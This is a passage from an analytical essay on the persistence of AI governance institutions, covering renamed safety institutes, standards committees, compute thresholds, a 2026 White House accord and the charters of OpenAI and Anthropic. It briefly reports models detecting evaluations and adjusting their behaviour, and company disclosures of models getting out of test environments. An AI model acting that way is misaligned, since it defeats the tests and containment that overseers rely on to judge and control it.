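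The institute's testing software may outlast both the "safety" and "security" versions of its name. In May 2024 the institute released Inspect, a free program for building and running tests of AI models, which outside researchers and companies also use. The theory of increasing returns would predict that Inspect will persist whatever the institute is called, because rewriting hundreds of tests for a different program would take many people far more work than renaming an office.

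Britain renamed its institute seven months after its change of government, but less than four weeks after Trump's inauguration and three days after an AI summit in Paris where the US vice-president criticised excessive caution about AI. Britain and the United States both declined to sign the summit's declaration. Foreign politics may therefore explain the British change as well as domestic politics does, and the two renamings are poor evidence that the two governments reached the same conclusion independently.

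The British institute has kept its budget of about £66 million a year and its larger staff, and has continued to publish. Its early funding may be one reason the change of name disrupted it less, since a steady budget let it hire senior people from AI companies and start multi-year projects. But both main parties also supported the institute, which could explain both the funding and the continuity.

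### A law in Brussels and an agency in Tokyo

The EU AI Office is the only body in this comparison whose main work rests on legislation. The European Commission, the EU's executive, created it inside its digital department by a decision in January 2024, and the AI Act followed that August. Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set this enforcement to begin in August 2026.

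However, the Act protects the AI Office's powers more than the office itself. It defines the office as a function of the Commission and treats every reference to the office as a reference to the Commission. Removing the powers would take a new law agreed by the European Parliament and the member states' governments, but merging or renaming the office would be much easier. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the office's duties, so the early pressure on its mandate has been to expand it.

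The EU AI Office differs from its counterpart in Washington partly because of timing. No leadership hostile to the AI Act has taken over the European Commission, which has had the same president throughout. The office has kept its name, but that is only weak evidence that its legal basis is strong, because nobody powerful has wanted to change the name.

Japan's government launched the Japan AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that already handled computer security and technical qualifications. Several ministries jointly direct the institute, which has kept its original name. It has no strong law behind it and no regulatory powers. It has concentrated on guidance for companies, including guides to evaluating AI systems and to attacking them in search of weaknesses.

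Recent guidance from Japan AISI shows how older methods can shape a new institution. The guidance covers incidents such as an AI system behaving uncontrollably, and it starts from the premise that "incidents are inevitable". It builds on the US agency NIST's framework for computer security incidents, which dates from 2004, and adds ways to observe and contain an AI system when nobody can see the reasons for its decisions. People already knew how to use the NIST framework, and no minister had to defend it.

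Japan has changed prime ministers since 2024, but the same party still leads the government. Its institute has therefore faced less pressure to change than the British and American ones, and it may have kept the word "safety" in its name only because nobody has had a reason to remove it.

### The network between them

Ten governments and the European Union's institutions took the first steps toward an international network of AI safety institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the United States hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco that November. The network has no treaty, and participation is voluntary. Members have run joint tests to see whether different teams get comparable results from the same model.

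The network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, and Britain became its coordinator. It has since published a list of agreed practices and open questions about evaluating AI. The United States, the network's first chair, remained a member. The new American administration probably found measurement an easier aim to accept than safety, so the name change may have been necessary to keep the network together.

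The renaming could still matter later, because a network devoted to measurement can stop once everyone agrees on how to run the test, while one founded to study safety has a reason to ask whether a model should be released. The network's publications so far don't show which kind it will be.

### What each body has kept

The table compares each body with itself as it was in its first year. "Kept" means the feature is broadly the same, even if the body has added to it.

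| Feature | US centre | British institute | EU AI Office | Japanese institute | International network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Changed, twice | Changed | Kept | Kept | Changed |
| Mandate | Changed: more on competition and industry, less on content and wider harms | Changed in part: bias out, crime in | Kept, with added duties | Kept | Changed: measurement in place of safety |
| Host | Kept: NIST | Kept: technology ministry | Kept: European Commission | Kept: technology agency | Changed: Britain coordinates |
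| Budget | Kept: $10 million a year | Kept: about £66 million a year | Changed: more staff | Unclear | Kept: members pay their own way |
| Legal basis | Kept: no statute | Kept: no statute | Changed: the AI Act added to a Commission decision | Kept: no statute of its own | Kept: no treaty |
| Testing | Kept, with more developers | Kept | Changed: power to compel access | Kept: mostly guidance | Kept: joint tests |
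| Publication | Changed: guidance continues, results on models stopped | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Independence | Changed: informal reporting to the White House | Kept: ministers in charge | Kept: inside the Commission | Kept: ministries in charge | Kept: depends on its members |

Some of these codes are debatable. The American entry for independence relies on anonymous officials and a reported plan, and someone else might code the British mandate as "kept". *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six AI governance arrangements, including the British institute, on qualities such as accountability and resilience. Rost was the only rater and similarly warns that another analyst could reasonably disagree on the borderline cases. A simple count of "kept" entries would also be misleading, because it would give a name as much weight as independence.

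Which features changed matters more than how many did. The American institute kept its outer structure, including its host, its budget and its lack of a statute, while its purpose, openness and line of command changed. The two national institutes that changed their names and mandates were in the two countries where the governing party changed, as theories based on power would predict. But this comparison covers only four governments, and the British and American changes were probably connected.

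### Conversion, continuity or too early to tell?

The American case looks like conversion for two reasons. The focus areas that NIST presented in March 2026 put spreading American AI ahead of protecting it. The government also kept the unit, its budget line and its agreements with developers, all of which were useful for the new purpose.

The argument for continuity is that the institute kept doing much the same work. Under Biden, it built the national security taskforce, signed the first testing agreements and began the series of technical guides, and Lutnick kept all three. Someone who joined in 2024 to test whether models could help to make a biological weapon could have done much the same job in 2026. On this view, the new names were mostly a matter of political presentation, and Carson was right to speak of a continuing core mission.

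Both readings fit part of the evidence, because the founders had given the institute several purposes. The new leaders kept the parts of its mission that they liked, dropped others and added economic competition. This is a milder form of conversion than in German apprenticeships, whose purpose was reversed. It also suggests that a broad founding mandate helps an institution survive a hostile government but gives that government more freedom to reshape it.

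It is harder to argue for continuity in publication and independence. When a testing body stops publishing its results and reports only inside the government, buyers, legislators and other developers no longer learn what its tests found. The British institute had no more legal protection, but it kept publishing through a change of governing party and a change of name.

Testing is marked "kept" in the table, but what it achieves may also be changing. Rost points out that recent models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour, and argues that even full access to a model's internal data and training records does not solve the problem. A test that was reliable in 2024 may be less reliable now, even though the institute runs it in the same way. This would be drift, which would not show up in a table of names, budgets and legal powers.

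It is too early to say that any of these changes will last. The American centre has had its 2025 mandate for only eighteen months and its link to the White House for less time. Congress could restore publication or the centre's formal independence, though the committee's bill would do neither. It is equally too early to say that the features that have stayed the same will last. The EU office has not faced a hostile Commission, the Japanese institute has not faced a new governing party, and the American centre has not operated under its new mandate with a president who dislikes it. An election could not bring in such a president before January 2029.

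## AI standards and the bodies that write them

A technical standard can outlast the office that wrote it because other documents refer to it. A legislature may protect companies that follow the standard, customers may put it in contracts, and auditors may train their staff to check for it. Anyone who wants to replace it must then change those laws, contracts and training too. The same increasing-returns mechanism kept the QWERTY keyboard in use, and in AI governance it should appear first in standards.

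At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), experts sent by national standards bodies draft a text, usually over about three years. Companies employ many of these experts and pay for their time. The national bodies then vote, and a draft passes if at least two thirds of the participating members who vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 30 members vote, eight can block it. Revisions need the same majorities, so eight members who prefer the old text can keep it. But ISO reviews each standard at least every five years, which gives critics a regular chance to seek changes.

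### The American risk framework

The National AI Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021 as part of an annual defence act, required NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, according to a House Science Committee (2026) hearing paper. NIST took comments from more than 240 organisations and published version 1.0 in January 2023. The framework divides a company's risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers responsibilities and policies, "map" covers the setting in which a system will operate, "measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers what the company does about the risks it finds.

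NIST expected to revise its AI Risk Management Framework. Schiff quotes the agency's statement that flexibility matters most where impacts are hard to foresee, and NIST promised a formal review by 2028. In July 2024 it added a companion document on generative AI without changing the original text, an example of layering.

The next US administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the original framework. This affects only a small part of the framework, such as a heading under "govern" on giving priority to workforce diversity when companies manage AI risks. The four functions don't depend on that heading, and the plan did not tell NIST to abandon them.

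By then others had built on the framework. Microsoft organised its 2024 report on responsible AI around the framework's four functions. As signed in May 2024, Colorado's AI Act accepted the framework as a benchmark for a reasonable risk management programme, though legislators later postponed the act. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives companies a defence if they substantially comply with NIST's companion document on generative AI.

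Both states referred to the latest version of NIST's text, and neither made it the only option. If NIST deletes a passage, the benchmark in the state law changes too, without a vote in the legislature. The references therefore help preserve the framework's status but do little to preserve its contents. They also give whoever controls NIST more influence than the framework's voluntary label suggests. A law that named the 2023 version would have protected the founders' text better, at the risk of tying companies to outdated advice.

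### The international and European committees

The main international committee on AI, known as SC 42, first met in Beijing in April 2018, with the American standards institute running its secretariat. Its most widely used standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. This management-system standard sets out how a company should organise its work by assigning responsibility, assessing risks, keeping records, checking the results and correcting mistakes. It does not set a required level of safety for models. An outside auditor can certify a company for three years, subject to yearly checks. Amazon's cloud business announced its certification in November 2024 and Anthropic in January 2025. Each certificate adds to the number of people whose work is based on this standard.

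The European committee, JTC 21, wrote a new standard for the quality management systems that the AI Act requires, rather than adopt ISO/IEC 42001. The international standard mainly concerns risks as the company defines them, while the Act concerns risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Europe did adopt SC 42's standard on terminology. Early international work thus shaped the vocabulary of the European standards but did not determine their requirements once a law required something different.

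In May 2023, when the AI Act was still a draft, the European Commission asked the committee for standards in ten areas by the end of April 2025. The committee missed that deadline. Its members had to turn broad legal terms such as "appropriate" accuracy into requirements that an auditor could check, and they had to reach consensus among national delegations. The first of the standards, on quality management, went out for public comment only in October 2025. That month the European standards organisations adopted emergency measures, including permission to skip a final vote on some drafts, and aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026.

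Companies were well represented in this work. *Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 members of JTC 21 and found that 55 percent worked for companies or consultancies. Consumer groups and trade unions can take part through European associations, but only national standards bodies vote. The figure shows who had time to attend but not whose wording was adopted, and some company experts may have argued for strict rules.

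The late standards helped delay part of the law. Most duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them, largely because the standards were not ready. It wanted the duties to start once standards were available, or by a set date at the latest. The European Parliament and the member states' governments preferred fixed dates, and in 2026 they agreed on 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

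A committee with no legislative power had thus helped decide when a law would take effect. Under the Commission's version, the committee would have had even more influence, since slow drafting could have kept the duties on hold until the final date. The amendments are evidence against strong lock-in, because the EU changed a major law within two years of passing it. But the dates were easier to change than the arrangement that caused the delay, and the Act still relies on privately written standards to detail its requirements.

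### Numbers that spread

Some of the most copied choices in AI law are numbers. Lawmakers wanted to single out the most capable models before anyone had tested them, so they used the amount of computation that goes into training. For most language models a good approximation is

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable values in the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens:

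6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) = 3.8 × 10^25.

That put it above the European threshold of 10^25 operations and below the American one of 10^26.

The American figure comes from *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the executive order President Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers training a model with more than 10^26 operations to report to the government on their training and safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The order did not explain how either number was derived, and both were provisional until the commerce secretary replaced them. Outside estimates at the time put the training of OpenAI's GPT-4, then the best-known model, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly a fifth of the general threshold.

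In December 2023, European negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute, which was low enough to include GPT-4. The AI Act presumes that a model above this threshold poses "systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce that risk. The threshold was a judgement about how many companies to cover and was not based on evidence that models become dangerous at that point.

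| Where the figure appears | Operations | What it triggers | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10^26 | Reports to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | A presumption of systemic risk | Has applied since August 2025, and the Commission may change it |
| US export rule, January 2025 | 10^26 | A licence to export some models | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
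| California's SB 53, September 2025 | 10^26 | Published safety plans and incident reports, with more duties for large companies | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | 10^26 | Similar duties | Signed into law |
| South Korea's decree under its AI Basic Act | 10^26 | Safety duties for the largest models | In force since January 2026 |

The American number has outlasted the order that introduced it. California's law uses the same number, and copying is a much more likely explanation than coincidence, even though lawmakers had only a few plausible powers of ten to choose from. The law also repeats the order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations", and an earlier Californian bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had used the same number.

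The order's own threshold may never have covered a released model. According to the research group Epoch AI, the computation used to train leading models was growing four to five times a year. At a fourfold rate, a model five times larger than GPT-4 would take

log 5 ÷ log 4 = 1.2 years

longer to arrive. By Epoch AI's estimates the first release above 10^26 was probably xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order. The lower European threshold soon covered far more models than when negotiators chose it. Epoch AI had identified over 30 by June 2025. This is a clear case of drift.

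Lawmakers anticipated the problem. The Commission can change the European figure without a new act of Parliament, and it can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its number of users. Schiff describes a related proposal to list important features of a model, including its size and training data, without fixing a threshold for any of them. Such a rule would stay current longer, but developers could not tell in advance whether it applied to them. In California, a state department must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, starting by January 2027. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that California's choices in carrying out the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. If so, a revised Californian number could spread as the old one did.

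The federal government has since resumed reviewing advanced models, but without a public threshold. PPC Land describes Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary testing as coming full circle in 17 months. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by O'Brien (2026), said that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". The need for some kind of review outlasted the rule. But outsiders do not know which models the unpublished framework covers, as Conner points out in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Other governments therefore cannot copy any threshold it contains.

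### Countries that arrive late

Few of the people who chose these numbers and drafted these standards came from poorer countries. Iluobe and Selvan (2026) argue in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* that current institutions will shape AI for decades and that countries that take part early are more likely to influence them. They think Africa is at particular risk because it mostly uses advanced AI developed elsewhere, has limited capacity to regulate it and has few seats in international forums. On this view, African governments will inherit rules that other countries wrote for their own companies and risks.

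Iluobe and Selvan read 35 speeches and statements by African governments and the African Union, along with national AI strategies. All 13 national strategies strongly emphasized economic development. Safety got little attention in six of them and a lot in Morocco's and Nigeria's. When governments discussed risks, they mostly meant present ones such as disinformation and biased systems. Kenya's strategy also named data colonialism and the power of large platforms as problems.

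Iluobe and Selvan acknowledge that this evidence shows what governments say in public and does not measure what governments do. It also does not test whether countries that were absent at the founding have less influence later. The low attention to safety could also reflect a reasonable choice by governments with urgent needs in health and electricity. Iluobe and Selvan consider that explanation incomplete because some of the harms have already reached African countries.

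Their argument is strongest for European standards. A software company in Nairobi that wants to sell a recruitment system in Germany will have to meet the AI Act's requirements, but Kenya has no vote in JTC 21. International committees are more open. A national standards body can join SC 42 at any time, and each participating member has one vote regardless of its country's size. That vote is worth less to a country that cannot spare experts for years of drafting, because drafters settle most of the wording before the ballot.

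Kenya was a late entrant to another AI governance body, the international network of AI safety institutes. It did not sign the Seoul statement that began the network, but it was a member by the network's first meeting six months later. Late entry was easy in this case because there were no binding rules to renegotiate.

Early texts have also been revised. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted an influential definition of an AI system in 2019 and rewrote it in 2023, and the EU then based its legal definition on the new version. The EU also postponed its own law, and the US government ordered changes to NIST's framework. But in each case a founder made the revision. These cases are good evidence that the first wording can change, but much weaker evidence that a country that had no part in writing it can change it.

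### The White House accord

American companies and officials are now making founding choices about audits. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump compared the document to "a constitution". He also called it "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties.

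*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. First, a company that trains and deploys the most advanced models should have internal controls that monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended. These controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into other systems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all recently disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments. Second, an internal team should check that the controls work. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check them again. Fourth, an independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

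The accord set no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold the first meeting of the board committee to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to complete any work.

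The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the minimum standards, so the first contracts may come before anyone has settled what the auditors should check against. A company might then ask its new auditor to help write the standards. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai 2026), the head of an assessment firm warns against this kind of arrangement, in which a firm reviews controls it helped to design.

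Desai also points out that the accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Accounting and security firms know how to examine a company's procedures and evidence, while specialists in testing AI know how a model might evade its safeguards. She thinks both kinds of expertise are necessary and neither is enough for every part of the job. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so it would benefit if accreditation became the norm, but the gaps she describes are real and could let two companies keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

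The content of the minimum standards is also open. The White House statement refers to "minimum internal standards for internal controls", as quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. That wording seems to let each company write its own standards, although the signatories also promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Auditors' reports go to a committee of the company's own board, and the terms Mascellino describes do not require the company to show them to the public or the government.

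The six signatories are the only companies with a formal part in these choices. Amazon and Microsoft have not signed, and neither have the smaller developers who may later face the same audits. Desai notes that a very expensive process could shut smaller firms out. These firms are in a similar position to the countries that Iluobe and Selvan describe, though American firms can lobby Congress.

The government still has time to intervene. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. The 120 days end on 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the minimum standards are due. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that two officials lead a working group on the accord, while a third is building a system for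 companies to report incidents. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a rival design, an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea and modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. The authority is private, but American law requires most brokers to belong to it and a government commission supervises it. A company would find it much harder to leave or influence a shared tester with similar backing than an auditor it hires itself.

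The theory of increasing returns suggests that it matters whether the first audits resemble each other. If all six companies buy roughly the same kind, customers, insurers and smaller developers may start to ask for it, and auditors will train people to provide it. If each company buys a different kind, the government would be freer to impose its own later. The accord allows for eventual laws or regulations, and legislators will probably begin with the audits companies are already buying, much as Colorado and Texas began with NIST's guidance.

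## The charters and ownership structures of AI companies

Under the White House accord, auditors will report to a committee of the AI company's own board. The effect of their reports therefore depends on who chooses the directors and what the directors owe to people other than shareholders. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic tried to settle both questions early with unusual rules, and both companies have since changed some of those rules.

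### OpenAI, from charity to benefit corporation

OpenAI's founders set it up as a Delaware non-profit in December 2015. They wrote in its certificate of incorporation that it existed for nobody's private gain and would try to release its technology as open source "when applicable". In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised in the charter to stop competing with another project and help it if that project shared OpenAI's values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI.

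The founders had announced pledges of $1 billion, but OpenAI later said it had received only about $130 million in donations. OpenAI concluded that it would need billions for computing power, and in March 2019 it created a company that could accept investors. The non-profit's board controlled the company, and investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their investment for the first investors. Anything above the cap would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Its licence to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI, and the non-profit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached it.

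#### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board used its main power on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. The founding documents allowed this. The directors did not answer to investors, and Microsoft had no seat on the board. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and many of them stood to make money from a planned share sale. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. A law firm's review later found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

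Employees and an investor, none of whom had a vote, overturned the board's decision to dismiss the chief executive that week without any change to the charter. Similarly, the landowners in Acemoglu and Robinson's model keep their labour system after losing formal power. The directors had explained their decision badly and prepared neither staff nor investors for it, so a better organised board might have succeeded. Still, any later board knows that dismissing the chief executive could lead most of the company's staff to leave.

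#### The restructuring of 2025

OpenAI proposed a larger change in December 2024, under which its for-profit company would become a public benefit corporation and the non-profit would keep a valuable stake but lose control. OpenAI argued that investors wanted ordinary shares and that it could not otherwise raise the money it needed. The Japanese investor SoftBank could sharply reduce its contribution to a $40 billion funding round if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

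Former employees, charities and labour leaders objected that control over AGI was the non-profit's most important asset and that no payment could replace it. In April 2025 a coalition petitioned California's attorney general to protect the charity's assets. OpenAI announced on 5 May, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, that the non-profit would stay in control after all. Ten days later, OpenAI told California's attorney general in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition advanced "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus and its commitment to its founding principles.

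The attorneys general of Delaware and California deserve much of the credit for keeping the non-profit in charge. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) confirms that OpenAI's first plan would have ended the non-profit's oversight of the business, and that the review lasted more than a year. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) put the terms into a signed agreement, under which the non-profit retains control of the new corporation.

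The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the non-profit can appoint and remove the corporation's directors, and that its Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a new product. On safety and security, the corporation's directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests. The non-profit had a year to find at least two directors who did not also sit on the corporation's board. When the deal closed, it had only one, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, so nearly everyone responsible for overseeing the corporation was also on its board.

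Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the non-profit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The board tried to do so in 2023 and failed, which partly contradicts his reasoning but supports his conclusion. The committee's power to stop a release may be easier to use than the power to dismiss Altman, since delaying one product threatens fewer people's jobs and savings.

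The non-profit gave up more on money than on control. The limit on investors' returns disappeared, and the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares. Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025) puts Microsoft's stake at 27 percent. Whether the exchange was fair depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old limits allowed investors and staff to receive $500 billion in total, and everything beyond that went to the non-profit. The real figures are not public and the order of payment was more complicated, but the comparison works the same way. If the company eventually pays out *T* billion dollars, the old and new terms give the non-profit the same amount when

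T − 500 = 0.26 × T, so T = 676.

If the company pays out $600 billion, the non-profit gets $156 billion from its shares under the new terms, compared with $100 billion under the limit. If it pays out $2 trillion, the non-profit gets $520 billion instead of $1.5 trillion. The new terms are therefore better for the non-profit if OpenAI does fairly well and much worse if it does extraordinarily well, which is the outcome the founders had in mind when they introduced the limit. The non-profit also received a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years, which could narrow the gap.

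The restructuring also requires an independent panel to verify any announcement by OpenAI that it has reached AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models no longer end at that point. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods last until the panel verifies AGI or until 2030, whichever comes first. At the same time, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's computing services.

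Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor who later started a competing company, sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its founding purpose. OpenAI called the suit an attempt to slow a competitor. In March 2025, a federal judge refused to stop the restructuring while the case continued, and OpenAI completed it before any jury heard Musk's claims. A donor has to persuade a court that a founding promise was enforceable, whereas state law already makes attorneys general responsible for protecting charitable assets.

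| Founding term | Its wording now | In practice | Who has enforced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to humanity and no private gain (2015) | Kept for the non-profit. The company has the same mission but can pay investors without limit | Partly in force | State attorneys general |
| Open-source release when applicable (2015) | Dropped in a later version of the certificate | OpenAI keeps its strongest models closed | Nobody, though Musk sued |
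| Stop competing with a safer project close to AGI (2018) | Kept through the 2025 restructuring | OpenAI has never publicly invoked it | Nobody |
| Non-profit control of the company (2019) | Kept, after a plan to end it | Staff and Microsoft overrode it in 2023. It gained powers over safety in 2025 | State attorneys general |
| Limit on investors' returns (2019) | Removed in 2025 | No longer in force | Nobody |
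| The board decides when AGI has arrived, and Microsoft's licence stops there | Replaced in 2025 | A panel verifies AGI, and the licence continues | Nobody |

Outside officials backed the founding terms that kept some force. The promise to help a safer competitor, by contrast, survived because it has never required OpenAI to give anything up. The attorneys general did not defend every founding term, since they accepted the end of the limit on returns. Because they are elected, how strictly California and Delaware hold OpenAI to the 2025 conditions will depend partly on who wins those elections.

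### Companies that foundations own

A non-profit that controls a large business is rare in the United States, partly because a 1969 tax law generally stops private foundations from holding more than a fifth of a company's voting shares. In Denmark, foundations control many large companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. The economist Steen Thomsen and three colleagues compared foundation-owned companies with other Danish firms in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018). The foundation-owned companies kept the same owner for longer, replaced managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer.

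This is encouraging for anyone who wants a founder's ownership structure to last, but it is little evidence that the founder's purpose will last too. Many Danish founders told their foundations to preserve the company, so survival was part of the purpose. OpenAI's charter could require the company to stop competing, and a foundation that took such a duty seriously might have to let the company shrink or close. Low turnover among managers may reflect patience, or it may mean that nobody can dismiss them.

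Selection could also explain part of the survival advantage. Danish founders usually hand a foundation a business that is already profitable and has a stable market, and weak firms are less likely to end up with a foundation. Such companies can grow slowly out of their own earnings, which AI developers have so far been unable to do, and every large funding round gives outsiders a chance to ask for better terms. Danish foundations also operate under a special law and a public supervisor, while OpenAI's conditions came out of a single negotiation.

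*Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), by Thomsen and the legal scholar Henry Hansmann, bears more directly on OpenAI's overlapping boards. It examined 113 foundation-owned Danish companies between 2003 and 2008 and found that companies performed better financially when the foundation's board was more clearly separated from the company's management. This result can't establish that separate boards protect a charitable mission, but it suggests that a foundation is a better owner when its directors are not judging their own decisions. By that standard, OpenAI began its new structure badly by having the same people on both boards.

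### Anthropic's Trust and its founders' share

Anthropic's founders, several of whom had left OpenAI, set it up from the start as a for-profit company with a public purpose. Its charter commits it to building advanced AI responsibly and "for the long-term benefit of humanity", as quoted in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Delaware law requires the directors to balance that purpose with profit and the interests of the people the company affects.

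Only shareholders, not the public, can sue to enforce this balance. In an unlisted company, they need at least 2 percent of the shares to do so. After a stock market listing, shares worth $2 million are enough. A benefit corporation can usually drop its purpose if the directors propose it and a majority of the shareholders' votes support it, unless the company's charter requires more.

Elon Musk's company xAI shows how easily a company can drop a public-benefit commitment made at its founding. It registered as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 and had given up the status by May 2024, a few months after Musk first sued OpenAI for abandoning its purpose. The public learned of the change only in August 2025, when CNBC found it in state records. xAI could make the change easily because the people who controlled the company wanted it and nobody outside had a right to object.

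Anthropic's first investment documents, from 2021, provided for a further protection, a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which the company replaced in 2023 with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic hold a special class of shares, Class T, that lets them elect and remove some of its directors. The number they can elect grows with time and with the money the company raises, and Anthropic promised in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that they would elect a majority within four years. They elected their first director in 2024, and by 2026 the directors they had chosen made up a majority of the board.

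Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. That should help preserve a founding culture, because people tend to choose successors like themselves. But two of the first five trustees left within about a year: Jason Matheny, who headed the research organisation RAND, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who left to join the US AI Safety Institute. The Trust lost much of its original expertise in AI risk and national security when they left.

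#### Who can change the Trust

Anthropic described the Trust as an experiment and made it possible to amend. Most changes need the agreement of the trustees and either the board or the other shareholders. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, a provision the company calls a "failsafe". The required supermajority rises as the trustees gain power. Anthropic explains that such a structure is rarely right on the first try and should need fewer changes later, when the stakes are higher.

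The reasoning is sensible and follows the same logic as Elkins and colleagues' finding that constitutions last longer when people can amend them. Critics replied that a trust meant to restrain investors should not depend on those investors choosing to hold back, and that Anthropic had not published the size of the supermajorities. Without those figures, outsiders could not tell whether abolishing the Trust would take five large investors or fifty.

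Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public brought another layer of control. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, the company will issue a single Class F share to an entity owned by its seven co-founders. That share will carry 50.1 percent of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, however many shares other people buy. It will not count in electing the trustees' directors, who remain a majority of the board, but it will decide who fills the other seats.

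Another new class of shares will give employees votes on certain limited matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He expects the founders to run the company as long as enough of them stay, and the Trust to take over after that. He also thinks the Trust still looks like a body for good corporate governance in general, with no special focus on AI safety.

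If he is right, the power to override the trustees has moved from investors towards the people who run and staff the company. This protects Anthropic's purpose against new shareholders who care only about profit, a serious danger for a company that has raised $141 billion by Mowshowitz's count. It offers less protection against the founders. At OpenAI in 2023, almost the entire staff sided with the chief executive against the board, so employees are unlikely to be a strong check in a dispute between trustees and founders.

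The founders' reasons fit Terry Moe's account of government agencies, in which people who expect to lose power lock in their choices while they still can. The founders would have risked losing control of every board seat the Trust did not fill if they had sold shares without a device of this kind. It is unclear whether the Trust itself has grown stronger or weaker since 2023, because its trustees now elect a majority of the directors, as promised, but have never publicly used that position to oppose the company's leaders.

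### Safety policies the companies can rewrite

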